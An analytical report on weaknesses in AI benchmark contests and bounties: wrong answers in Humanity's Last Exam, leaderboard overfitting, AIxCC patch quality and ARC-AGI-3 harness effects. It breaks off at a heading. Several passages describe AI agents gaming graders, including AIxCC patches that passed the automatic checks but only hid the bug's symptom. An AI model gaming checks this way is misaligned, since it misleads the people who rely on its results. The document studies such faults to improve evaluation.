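The question contest for Humanity's Last Exam shows how a contest can select for faulty entries even when its organisers invite experts and review their work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a data company, wanted questions that the best models of 2024 could not answer correctly. They offered $500,000 in total, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors could also become co-authors of the paper.

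Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested each question on several leading models, and a question generally went forward only if the models failed. The organisers recorded more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed on about 13,000 of them. After human review, the first public version contained 3,000 questions.

A model may fail a question because the question is hard or because the official answer is wrong. Suppose 5 percent of the 70,000 attempts, or 3,500, had a wrong official answer. The models would have failed nearly all of these, since a model rarely gives the same wrong answer as the author. They would then have made up 27 percent of the 13,000 questions that went to human review.

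Better models would have made this problem worse by answering more of the sound questions. If only 7,000 questions had gone to review, the same 3,500 faulty ones would have made up half of them. The 5 percent is only an assumption, but the problem would arise with any reasonable figure. The prizes may have added to the problem, because a contributor whose question was too easy could keep rewording it until the models failed, and one way to make them fail is to make the question ambiguous.

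The human reviewers were supposed to remove faulty questions, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify a solution fully if doing so would take more than five minutes. Five minutes is enough to judge whether a question is clear and on topic, but often not enough to check an answer in a specialised field. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms*, the organisers' decisions were final and winners would be notified before the paper came out. Most outsiders therefore couldn't check the questions until the organisers had chosen the winners.

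#### The audits

After releasing the exam, the organisers offered rewards for reporting major errors. Scale AI said it would pay only the first person to report each error and might not pay for every valid report. People who posted errors publicly were disqualified. This second bounty ended on 21 March 2025, and the exam was later cut to 2,500 questions.

Many errors remained. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for scientific research, used human experts and AI to review the chemistry and biology questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29 percent had answers that were wrong or misleading according to the published literature. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions it had checked.

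The organisers responded with their own review and revised their paper. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with the official answer on 15.4 percent of the public questions, and on about 18 percent in biology, chemistry and health. The 18 percent would rise to 25 percent, close to FutureHouse's result, if one dissenting expert were enough to fault a question. They argue that several experts should review each question because one may know an old paper the others missed. Some questions also draw on laboratory experience that isn't in the literature.

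This is a reasonable defence against the highest estimate, though the organisers had an interest in a low one. Even their own figure of 15.4 percent is about 385 questions. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep correcting and extending.

#### Alibaba's revision

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined all 2,500 questions. The researchers work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the author's explanation. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, to show where their answers differed from the official one. Alibaba's experts then made the final decision.

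The reviewers approved 668 questions without changes, revised 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions already had correct answers and needed changes only to the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. The reviewers couldn't settle most of the doubtful questions in physics, engineering and the humanities, so they marked those as uncertain.

One way to speed up language models is to have a small model draft text and a larger one accept or reject each word. One revised question was about how often drafted words would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The official answer was less than 100 percent of the time, because different calculations on a graphics chip produce slightly different rounding errors. Alibaba's experts changed it to exactly 100 percent, which is correct in theory, though an engineer who has run such a system might still defend the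 original answer.

The revisions changed models' scores considerably. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 33.4 to 43.3 percent on the text-only questions, and from 14.4 to 52.5 percent on those where the researchers had changed the question or answer.

These two gains also give a rough idea of how many questions the researchers changed. If GPT-5.2's score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 9.95 ÷ 38.04, or 26 percent, of the total. The same calculation gives the same figure for four of the other six models in the results. This is not an exact error rate, because some of the changes only fixed notation and some of the uncertain questions may be wrong. But it is closer to FutureHouse's 29 percent than to the organisers' 15.4 percent.

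Alibaba's method may exaggerate the gains. Models helped to identify suspicious answers and sometimes proposed corrections, so the new answers may be biased towards those that models tend to give. Alibaba also sells models, so it benefits if errors in the benchmark explain some of their failures.

### What better checks would cost

#### Blind solves by people

In a blind solve, someone who hasn't seen the solution attempts the task using only the instructions. This is a good way to find missing files, ambiguous wording and impossible tasks. METR required a blind solve for every task it bought. Its base price was three times the cost of having a person do the task, so paying a professional for the blind solve would use about a third of it, or $1,000 out of $3,000.

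METR let authors find their own testers and share the bounty with them, which saved METR work but gave the testers a reason to approve the task. A sponsor could assign testers at random, but would have to recruit and manage them.

Having experts blind-solve all 13,000 questions for Humanity's Last Exam would have cost $2.6 million, more than five times the prize money, if each question took two hours at $100 an hour. Checking only the 550 prize winners this way would have cost $110,000. That would have kept many faulty questions from winning prizes, but not from entering the exam.

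Blind solves are less useful against reward hacking, because a person trying to do the task properly won't look for ways to fool the grader.

#### Attacks by models and rivals

A sponsor could instead tell a strong model to get the highest possible score without doing the task. This needs little human time, and the sponsor can repeat it whenever a better model appears. But it reveals only the tricks the model can find, and someone still has to confirm that a suspicious success is a cheat. The OpenEnv hackathon came close by running a standard model on the entries and having engineers look for exploits, but its published rules didn't mention telling the model to cheat.

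Contestants could attack each other's graders too. In the AIxCC final, one team's crashing input could expose another team's weak patch. An environment contest could pay $500, deducted from the rival's prize, to the first person who shows that a rival's grader accepts an empty answer. The bug bounty for Humanity's Last Exam is a partial precedent, although it paid people to find wrong answers only after the contest and missed many that later auditors found.

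AgentBeats, the wider competition that included the OpenEnv Challenge, had a structure that could help organisers check submitted environments. According to Berkeley RDI, teams first built benchmarks, and then teams built agents to compete on them. More than 1,300 teams had joined by January 2026. Berkeley RDI reported that the first-phase judges included people who had worked on well-known benchmarks.

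The second phase tests the benchmarks much harder than a panel could, because many teams compete for high scores. But a team that finds a weak grader can exploit it to raise its score and has no reason to report it. For the last round, Berkeley RDI asked for agents without special-case lookup tables or benchmark-specific code. To improve the benchmarks, it would also need to pay teams for reporting faults or inspect the highest-scoring attempts.

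#### Paying in stages

AISI first paid successful applicants £2,000 for computing, and paid the main bounty only after they submitted an evaluation that met its criteria. Builders could therefore afford to start and still had a reason to fix problems. The main burden on AISI was staff time, since its technical staff reviewed each design and then gave feedback on the work. AISI had to extend its application deadline because of unexpectedly high interest, and each extra application meant more reviewing.

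None of the published rules for these bounties and contests provided for holding back money in case faults appeared after acceptance. A sponsor could pay $3,000 of a $5,000 bounty when it accepts an environment and the other $2,000 three months later if nobody has found a serious fault. Builders would want a larger bounty in return for waiting, and the sponsor would need a fair way to settle disputes like the one about rounding errors.

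#### Paying after a training run

The most direct test is to train a model on the environment and see what it learns. Before training, the trick in the earlier example appeared once in 10,000 attempts. If training makes cheating common enough to appear in one in ten high-scoring attempts, a reviewer who reads 50 of those attempts has more than a 99 percent chance of seeing it.

The reviewer would also need a second measure of success that the model hadn't trained on. If the success rate measured by the environment's grader rises from 20 to 70 percent, but human reviewers find that the model solves only 25 percent of the tasks, most of the improvement is fake.

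None of the programmes' rules made a prize depend on a training run by the organisers, although the OpenEnv Challenge required contestants to supply training code. Prime Intellect has trained its own model on contributed environments, but it awards a bounty when it accepts the code, so a fault that appears during training is found too late to affect the payment.

Cost is the main obstacle. At Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 of computing per task, a contest with 100 entries of 20 tasks each would need $4.8 million to train on every task. Training on only the best five entries would cost $240,000, nearly as much as SafeBench's total prize money. A smaller model would be much cheaper to train (hjerpe's training took about seven hours on one rented graphics chip), but it might miss tricks that a stronger model would find.

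A sponsor could reduce the cost by using cheap automatic checks on every entry, blind solves on perhaps the best 20, and training runs on the best five. It would have to publish the model, the number of attempts and the required improvement in advance. Otherwise a contestant with a sound environment could lose the prize because the sponsor's training software was badly set up.

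## Whether winners do well outside the contest

A contest with a sound grader can still reward a system that does badly everywhere else. Overfitting to the contest takes four forms, and each needs a different check:

| Overfitting to | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | A system repairs the flaws its builders practised on, but not new flaws of the same sort | Try it on new flaws made in the same way |
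| Task format | A system works only if each project comes with a ready-made test program | Try it on projects without one |
| Computing setup | A system needs a large cloud budget or one particular way of storing its notes | Run it on the computers its users will have |
| Grader | A patch stops the crash but leaves the mistake that caused it | Have a programmer read the patch |

A held-out test checks only for overfitting to the test items. The hidden items usually have the same format as the practice items, run on the same computers and go to the same grader.

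### How a leaderboard can leak a hidden test

Kaggle, a website that had hosted more than 1,400 machine learning contests by 2019, ranks contestants on a public leaderboard while a contest is running. Contestants submit predictions for items whose answers they can't see. Kaggle bases the leaderboard on some of the items and keeps the scores on the rest private until the end, when those private scores decide the winner.

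A score can differ from a submission's true success rate by luck. Suppose contestants fix k submissions in advance and Kaggle scores them all on the same n items. The chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). With 4,000 items, a single score will be within 2.1 percentage points of the true rate at least 95 percent of the time. With 1,000 submissions, the margin that covers all the scores at once, at the same confidence, is 3.6 points. The margin grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of k.

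This guarantee fails once contestants use earlier scores to design later submissions, which leaderboards encourage. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the problem. Suppose every answer is yes or no, and a contestant submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. About half will score slightly above 50 percent on the public items. The contestant keeps those lists and combines them by majority vote.

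Each lucky list is right on about 50.6 percent of the 4,000 public items on average. The vote adds up these small advantages, so the combined list should score about 61 percent on them. It will still score about 50 percent on the private items, because the leaderboard gave no information about those. Blum and Hardt prove that the false gain grows at least in proportion to the square root of k/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of public items, so four times as many submissions would roughly double it.

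Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard that reports a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so contestants learn almost nothing about the test data from small lucky gains. With k submissions and n test examples, the error in the reported best score grows at most with the cube root of log(k)/n, whatever the contestants do. When Blum and Hardt applied a version of this rule to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest about photo quality, only a few of the top ten entries changed places.

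AIxCC's final couldn't leak in this way because teams had no access to their systems once it began. The final's weakness was its small number of test items.

### How much 63 flaws can tell

The seven AIxCC finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86 percent. If we treat the 63 as a random sample from a large pool of similar flaws, the standard error of a success rate p is √(p(1 − p)/63). For 86 percent, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points, so the 95 percent range is about 77 to 94 percent. The teams patched 43 flaws, or 68 percent, with a 95 percent range of about 57 to 80 percent. The general bound used for the leaderboard holds for any success rate, so its margin is wider, at 17 points either way.

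These margins matter when a sponsor compares systems. Suppose one system can find 70 percent of such flaws and another 60 percent. If luck affects the two systems independently, the worse one will find more of the 63 flaws in about one contest in ten. Testing both on the same flaws makes this less likely, since neither gets an easier set.

But the uncertainty is larger than the formula gives, because the flaws weren't independent. The five shadowsocks flaws were all the same mistake, and six other flaws were in a single test program for the Java project pdfbox. The 86 percent also combines the systems' results, so any one system installed alone would probably do worse.

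### The study of 120 Kaggle contests

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined 120 Kaggle contests and found little overfitting. Researchers had once expected leaderboards to cause serious overfitting. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited Kaggle contests as clear evidence, because scores on the reused test set and the final one were often quite different. Moritz Hardt co-wrote both papers, as well as the one with the random-guessing attack, so he had no obvious reason to play the problem down.

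The researchers chose contests that required contestants to sort items into categories and had at least 1,000 submissions. They compared each submission's public and private scores. The two rose together, even in a contest with more than 35,000 submissions. If contestants had been overfitting, the public scores would have kept rising while the private scores levelled off.

The researchers looked most closely at 34 contests scored by simple accuracy. In 29 of them, the average gap between public and private scores was within about 2 percentage points, and it favoured the private score about as often as the public one. The other five had unusual test sets. Three had a public or private set of about 200 items or fewer, one had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people, and one hadn't divided its items randomly.

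The best submissions showed slightly more overfitting. Among the top 10 percent, the gap reached about 1 point in some large contests, and a stricter statistical test showed more discrepancies than chance would explain. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test items, which keeps the standard error to half a point or less, compared with up to 6.3 points for 63 items.

Blum and Hardt had already offered an explanation for results like these. A contestant who checks the leaderboard only to see whether a new model clearly beats the last one behaves much as their safer leaderboard would require.

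Later work mostly agrees, except when tests are small. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports surprisingly little harm from reusing tests. It cites a similar result for ImageNet, an image recognition test, where models ranked in much the same order on new photographs as on the old ones. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that choosing a model's settings by repeatedly testing it on the same data did no harm in about 60 percent of runs.

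Varoquaux's *Model evaluation, a machine-learning bottleneck* gives less reassuring examples from medicine. Contestants overfit the public set in a contest that offered €10,000 in incentives for identifying autism from brain images. In a Kaggle contest about schizophrenia with only 120 test items, the improvements were smaller than the noise. A contest for safety-relevant skills may resemble these more than the large Kaggle contests, because each test item can take an expert days to build.

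The Kaggle study can't show whether contest entries overfit to the format, the computing setup or the grader, because public and private items normally came from the same pool and were scored in the same way. In a medical contest, for example, a model that relied on a quirk of one hospital's scanner would have had matching public and private scores but failed at the next hospital. Roelofs and colleagues did not study such changes of setting, but suspected that they were a more pressing problem than reused tests.

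### What simple tools could do in AIxCC

After AIxCC, Zhang and colleagues ran simpler tools on the 63 planted flaws. One was a standard fuzzer, which ran on 16 processor cores for up to six hours per test program. Across three runs, it found a total of 34 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The organisers had made many of the C flaws easy to find so that those challenges would test patching and duplicate handling instead.

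The researchers tried patching with two simple AI agents, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Claude Code, a general coding assistant, correctly fixed 33 flaws for about $120 in model fees. MultiRetrieval, a small agent for repairing security flaws, correctly fixed 31 for about $222.

Combining these results with the official totals gives the following breakdown:

| | Both contest systems and simple tools | Only contest systems | Only simple tools | Neither |
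|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 32 | 22 | 2 | 7 |
| Flaws patched | 27 | 16 | 9 | 11 |

The 22 flaws that only the contest systems found are good evidence of an advance. To trigger some of them, a system had to build a valid spreadsheet or PDF, or work backwards through a compression step. Random changes to an input rarely do this. Nearly all the teams used parallel fuzzing too, so Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to language models. The systems still failed on two flaws that required cryptographic calculations, because the models kept getting the calculations wrong.

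The simple tools had an easier job than the contest systems. The researchers told the fuzzer which test programs could reach a flaw, gave the patching agents an input that triggered it, and allowed several tries. The tools also didn't have to manage dozens of projects for six days. The fuzzer and MultiRetrieval came from software that Team Atlanta had released, so other entrants couldn't have downloaded them in 2023. Even so, the researchers concluded that a system that reliably applied such basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

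A sponsor should therefore find out what simple tools can do before setting the prize. Zhang and colleagues suggest that organisers enter their own baseline systems. If a baseline already finds half the flaws, the sponsor could plant harder ones or pay only for results beyond the baseline.

#### Clues in the planted flaws

Planted flaws can contain clues that real flaws lack. At least three of the flaws planted in AIxCC were backdoors marked with the word "flag", a convention from hacking games. A system could fix them by deleting the marked code.

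The size of a code change was another clue. Recent changes in which the organisers planted a flaw were 163 to 1,407 lines long, while those without planted flaws ranged from about 3,200 lines to more than a million. A system could have used length alone to decide where to search hardest. Of the 22 flaws that only the contest systems found, 15 were in the short changes, so the systems might have done less well on ordinary software updates.

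Every scored project also came with harnesses. The final included five challenges without them, but DARPA didn't score those. A maintainer whose project has no harness would have to write one first, and the contest results don't show whether the systems could write one themselves.

#### Projects that broke the systems' assumptions

Some contest systems missed flaws that the fuzzer found, because some projects didn't work as the systems' builders had expected. The image library libavif started its tests in an unusual way. Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, produced 47 test programs of 455 megabytes each, enough to fill a contest system's disk or memory. One flaw in systemd caused a crash only on the second run, so contest systems that tested an input once discarded valid proof of it. A flaw in the video decoder dav1d required a different kind of error detector, which only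 Trail of Bits' system handled.

Software outside a contest has many such surprises. The contest rules prevented engineers from fixing these problems as they appeared. In ordinary use, an engineer could fix most of them, but that takes skilled work for each new project, and the contest score doesn't measure how much.

### Patches that passed the tests but were wrong

The contest also offers evidence about overfitting to the grader. Claude Code produced patches that passed every automatic check for 53 of the 63 flaws. Two reviewers independently read these patches and rejected those for 20 of the 53 flaws (38 percent). For MultiRetrieval, they rejected 26 of 57 (46 percent).

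Some patches hid a bug's symptom without fixing the bug. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, an agent might limit the number of repetitions without correcting the loop. One libavif patch stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of images. A systemd patch removed an instruction that released memory, so the program would have gradually used more and more memory.

The automatic checks confirmed that the patched program compiled, no longer crashed on the known input and passed its functional tests. These checks would also be natural in a training environment, but if a developer had used them to train a model on these tasks, about two in five of the rewarded patches would have been wrong.

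The contest systems' own patch accuracy varied widely:

| Team | Patches counted | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Shellphish | 11 | 100% |
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 79.2% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 33.3% |
| Theori | 63 | 31.7% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 23.3% |

Together, these come to 99 accurate patches out of 202. Zhang and colleagues say the contest systems mostly had lower rates of wrong patches than the simple agents, but the rates measure different things. Under DARPA's rules, a sound patch could count as inaccurate because it duplicated another, while reviewers looked at the simple agents' patches only if they had passed the automatic checks. Stronger evidence for the contest systems is that they correctly fixed several flaws for which the simple agents had produced only bad patches.

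The more accurate systems generally tested each patch against several crashing inputs, fuzzed the patched program, or had a language model criticise the patch. Shellphish had a perfect record, but on only 11 patches, and the researchers attribute it partly to which flaws those patches addressed.

Reading the simple agents' patches took two person-weeks. At that rate, reading one system's patches for all 63 flaws would take about a week. A sponsor who spends millions on prizes can afford this, and could publish the reviewers' rejection rate alongside the official scores.

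### Flaws that nobody planted

Flaws that nobody planted are a better test of whether the systems work on real software, because they contain no clues from the organisers. Published counts of these flaws differ. The count was 18 when DARPA announced the winners. Six were in C and 12 in Java, and the systems had patched 11, all in Java, according to CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws in 10 projects, 12 of which had been patched.

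Woeste's *Hack to the Future* gives a total of 27. She works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which coordinated reporting the flaws to maintainers. OSTIF chose a security firm, Ada Logics, to check the candidate flaws, and the firm's engineers reproduced all 27. The totals of 25 and 27 most likely differ because Zhang and colleagues counted distinct flaws, while OSTIF counted reports, a few of which may have shared a cause. The figure of 18 came before this checking was complete.

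The systems were worse at patching real flaws than planted ones. They found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, a ratio of 80 percent, compared with 12 out of 25, or 48 percent, for the real ones. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to luck alone, but the two groups contained different kinds of flaw. Most of the real Java flaws let an input use up the program's memory or its call stack (the space it uses to keep track of unfinished tasks). The systems also had trouble with similar planted flaws.

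Nobody knows how many real flaws the projects contained, so it's impossible to say what share the systems found.

#### Why some maintainers didn't count them

A reproducible crash is not always a security problem. According to Woeste, some of the 27 issues fell outside the project's threat model, which describes the attacks the project tries to prevent. Apache POI is a Java library for reading Microsoft Office files. Its maintainers tell users to "expect any type of Exception when processing documents", so they don't treat a document that causes an exception as an attack.

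Other projects had already fixed the flaw by the time the engineers reproduced it. Woeste thinks this was probably because teams had given the projects their testing harnesses, which then found the same bugs. OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continually fuzzes open-source software, had already found one of the issues, but the affected project hadn't fixed it.

She doesn't say how many of the 27 fell into each group, so we know only that the number of new security problems is below 27. But a bug outside a library's threat model can still matter to its users. A hospital that accepts documents from the public would want to know that a single file could crash its server, even if POI's maintainers consider preventing this the hospital's responsibility.

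AIxCC awarded points for a crash whether or not the project's maintainers would care about it. Woeste suggests that future systems read a project's documentation before reporting anything. A contest could encourage this by giving each project a written threat model and deducting points for reports outside it. Several teams have since found flaws in other projects, whose maintainers could judge the reports without contest rules.

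### ARC-AGI-3 and the computing setup

ARC-AGI-3, a set of video-game-like puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, provides the clearest recent example of dependence on the computing setup. At each step, an AI agent sees a grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but it has to work out the rules and goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number first-time human players need. A score of 100 percent means that the agent completed every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

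#### Hidden games and milestone prizes

Contestants can practise on public games, but ARC Prize ranks them on hidden ones. The first contest, a 30-day preview in 2025, used three hidden games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* reports that the winning agent, from the research company Tufa Labs, scored 12.58 percent and the runner-up scored 6.71 percent.

ARC Prize (2026) added two milestone prizes to the 2026 contest for the best open-source entries, with deadlines at the end of June and September. It awarded $37,500 at the first milestone. Everyone can then copy the leading entries and improve on them before the final deadline, which reduces the secrecy that prizes can encourage.

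Tufa Labs came first in June with a fairly small open-weight model that played by writing and running Python code. The next two entrants showed pictures of the board to another open-weight model and asked it to choose the next moves. Tufa Labs reported that hand-built tools made its agent worse, and the third-placed entrant, Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, got his best result after turning off most of his system's extra features. This limited evidence suggests that simple, general methods carried over to the hidden games better than elaborate ones.

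Murad also found that results on the public games did not predict leaderboard results well. This does not necessarily conflict with the Kaggle study, because Kaggle's public and private items were usually random draws from one pool, whereas the hidden ARC games are different games from the public ones. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.33 percent on the public games and 7.78 percent on a hidden set. Such gaps may also arise because the hidden games are harder.

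Scores were much higher by the end of the contest. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56 percent. In a parallel contest on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of static puzzles, four teams passed the 85 percent threshold and shared a $150,000 bonus. The best scored 91.25 percent, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03 percent. All the winning systems are open source and can run offline, so anyone can test them on other problems.

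#### The same model with different scores

Companies' models get their ARC-AGI-3 scores outside the Kaggle contest, and the scores depend heavily on the software around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense older parts of a long game. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six levels with these settings.

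Zeng and colleagues had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. With this method, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games. But they used a more powerful setting to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which raises the average. They could also study the public games while designing their method. Only a test on hidden games could show how much of the gain came from a better method and how much from overfitting to the public games.

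OpenAI's next models scored very differently depending on the setup, even in ARC Prize's own tests. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on hidden games with the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports a score of 99.9 percent with OpenAI's setup. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100 percent (TecStudio, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026). It used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and scored 70.3 percent with the standard one.

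On the standard setup, the newer model scored 7.6 points higher than the older one. Changing only the setup raised the newer model's score by 29.7 points, almost four times as much.

Both scores are defensible. A standard setup is useful for comparing models from different companies, because none can win through better surrounding software. But it may handicap a model whose developer trained it to keep its reasoning, and a customer who can turn that setting on would get the better performance. The relevant score for a user is the one the system gets in the setup they will have.

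### Rules that check more than the test items

Some contest organisers have tested for more than one kind of overfitting. In 2020, OpenAI helped to run two contests for methods of training game-playing agents. In one of them, the Procgen contest, organisers tested entries in the 16 public game environments and in four secret ones. A method that worked only in the public games would have done badly in the secret ones.

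In the MineRL contest, teams tried to train an agent to obtain a diamond in Minecraft. The organisers retrained the top teams' final models from scratch, using 8 million samples from the game and four days on one graphics chip. This meant a team couldn't win with a lucky training run or a bigger computer, and its method had to work when somebody else ran it. Both contests tested agents only in games, so success in them is weak evidence about any other task.

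The sponsor of a patching contest could hold back part of the prize while independent engineers try the best three systems on a few projects that come without harnesses. The engineers could give each system a budget that a small software team could afford. Team Atlanta spent about $2,000 per challenge in the AIxCC final, and Zhang and colleagues recommend a separate track with limited resources. The engineers could also ask the projects' maintainers which patches they would accept.

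## What happens to contest results afterwards

People often use something from a contest other than the winning program. A contest also produces ideas, experienced people, test material and the infrastructure used to run it, and any of these can outlast the program. DARPA's vehicle races, for example, supplied later self-driving projects with engineers and a laser sensor, while the winning car remained a prototype.

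### The Cyber Grand Challenge systems

Mayhem, which won the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016, slowly became a commercial product. The Defense Department bought the technology in 2017 from its makers, a Pittsburgh startup called ForAllSecure, under a seven-figure contract, according to CyberScoop's *The tech behind the DARPA Grand Challenge winner will now be used*. A later contract made Mayhem available to any American military or intelligence organisation, with a ceiling of $45 million. (A ceiling is the most the government may spend, not what it has spent.)

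In the contest, Mayhem found flaws, patched programs and chose when to attack or defend. ForAllSecure's *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of Defense* explains that each of these abilities needed years of work before customers could use it. The company concentrated on finding flaws because its early users advised it to. Those users tried dozens of versions, including version 0.4, which the company calls "terrible". Making Mayhem work both on the military's closed networks and in companies' cloud accounts took perhaps 20 percent longer.

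ForAllSecure held back automatic patching because lawyers thought that customers who let Mayhem alter a commercial program might break the program's licence or lose their right to support. This problem had never come up in the contest, and AIxCC largely avoided it by using open-source software, whose licences allow changes.

Mayhem's ability to find flaws did carry over to real software. ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* describes running it on objdump, a standard tool for inspecting programs. Other people had already fuzzed the code heavily and bug reports had slowed, but Mayhem found more than 10 new bugs in about 60 hours on one workstation. The company chose this example and had a product to sell, but the bugs are on public record and the maintainer fixed them.

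Bugcrowd, a company that organises security testing, announced in November 2025 that it was buying ForAllSecure, since renamed Mayhem Security (Bugcrowd, 2025). Mayhem Security had 11 employees, according to CRN's *Bugcrowd Acquires Mayhem Security To Boost Autonomous App Testing*. The winning technology was still in use nine years after the contest, but it hadn't grown into a large business.

Shellphish, which came third in the Cyber Grand Challenge, released much of its code. Help Net Security's *Open sourced* warned at the time that the release was incomplete and jumbled. Shellphish wrote in *The Mechanical Phish* that the system had "an absurd amount of components" because nobody had built anything like it before. The team's experience lasted longer than its code. Shellphish returned for AIxCC and reached the final, as did the Cyber Grand Challenge veterans on Team Atlanta.

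#### The test programs

By August 2016 DARPA had released the source code of more than 100 programs with deliberate flaws. At first they ran only on DECREE, the contest's stripped-down operating system. Trail of Bits adapted them to ordinary computers, mostly by replacing DECREE's seven system calls with native equivalents, and published them as *cb-multios*.

Trail of Bits' *Your tool works better than mine?* (2016) suggests that these programs might prove to be the contest's most useful product. Each program comes with inputs that trigger its known flaws, tests of its normal functions, and a patch. A researcher can therefore measure how many flaws a tool finds per hour, or check whether a repair breaks something else. That is difficult with ordinary software, because nobody has a full list of its flaws.

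Trail of Bits was very confident that people had found all the flaws in the released programs. Finding every flaw is hard to guarantee, even in software written for a contest. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* notes that contestants' systems fixed unintended flaws as well as intended ones. The laboratory keeps the challenges, submissions and scores online, along with tools for running a similar event.

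Test programs are much easier to reuse than a contest system. A researcher has to compile only one small program, whereas reviving Mechanical Phish requires getting all its components working together.

### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to whoever could improve its predictions of customers' film ratings by 10 percent. It measured accuracy by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error. A system that is exactly right about half the films and off by one star on the other half has an error of √0.5, or about 0.71 stars.

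A year later, a team won a progress prize for an improvement of 8.43 percent. It had spent more than 2,000 hours on a combination of 107 algorithms, and it gave Netflix the code. Netflix used only two of the algorithms, according to Amatriain's *Big & Personal*, an account from inside the company. One, matrix factorisation, describes each customer and each film with a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the lists match. It had an error of 0.8914. The other, a simple neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine, had an error of 0.8990. Blending the two reduced the error to 0.88.

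Even these two algorithms needed more work. The team had built them for the contest's 100 million ratings, but Netflix had more than 5 billion. The algorithms also couldn't adapt as customers added new ratings. Netflix fixed both problems and was still using the algorithms in 2013.

The winner of the $1 million Netflix Prize reached the 10 percent target two years after the progress prize by blending hundreds of models. Netflix tested some of the winner's new methods and decided that the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work.

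By then, Netflix also had less need for predicted ratings. It was moving from DVDs to streaming, where it could see what people watched, and it wanted to choose which titles to show and in what order. Customers might not want to watch a film that evening even if they would rate it highly. Predicted ratings became one input to the ranking, alongside others such as popularity.

Pursuing the 10 percent target may also have been a poor use of two years. People don't rate films consistently, which limits how accurately any system can predict their ratings, and Amatriain reports that the target was fairly close to this limit. Netflix got the algorithms it used from the progress prize. It also benefited from a blog post in which one contestant, Simon Funk, described an efficient way to apply matrix factorisation to very large collections of ratings.

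### Why the AIxCC systems were hard to reuse

DARPA tried to make reuse easier by requiring finalists to publish their systems. According to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, the licence had to be approved by the Open Source Initiative. Such licences let anyone, including companies, use and change the code without asking.

All seven finalists published their systems. But in March 2026, more than six months after the final, Chin, Kim and colleagues found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems remained "largely unusable outside their original teams". Most of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, and Team Atlanta led the project, so they were criticising their own system too. They were also introducing a solution, which gave them some reason to emphasise the problem.

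They identified three causes. The first was duplicated infrastructure. Every team had built its own way to start and coordinate programs, limit spending on language models, and rebuild software to test a patch. Five of the seven used the same open-source gateway to reach language models, yet each wrote its own budget controls. Whenever an AI company changes how programs connect to its models, all seven teams have to make similar repairs.

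The systems also depended on the contest's cloud setup, which the organisers shut down after the final. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. It sent instructions directly to Microsoft's cloud service as it ran, so it couldn't simply run on a large office computer instead.

Finally, each system's components were hard to separate. If Atlantis had the better fuzzer and Trail of Bits' Buttercup the better patcher, a researcher who wanted both would have to rebuild one of them inside the other system. This also made it hard to learn which techniques had earned the points, because the scores applied to whole systems.

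"Largely unusable" is a little too strong for some of the systems. Chin and colleagues' own comparison shows that Trail of Bits, Theori and the Fuzzing Brain team had released standalone versions since the final, and Shellphish had published a guide to running its system locally. But none of the seven systems had components that others could easily take out and combine.

#### How OSS-CRS works

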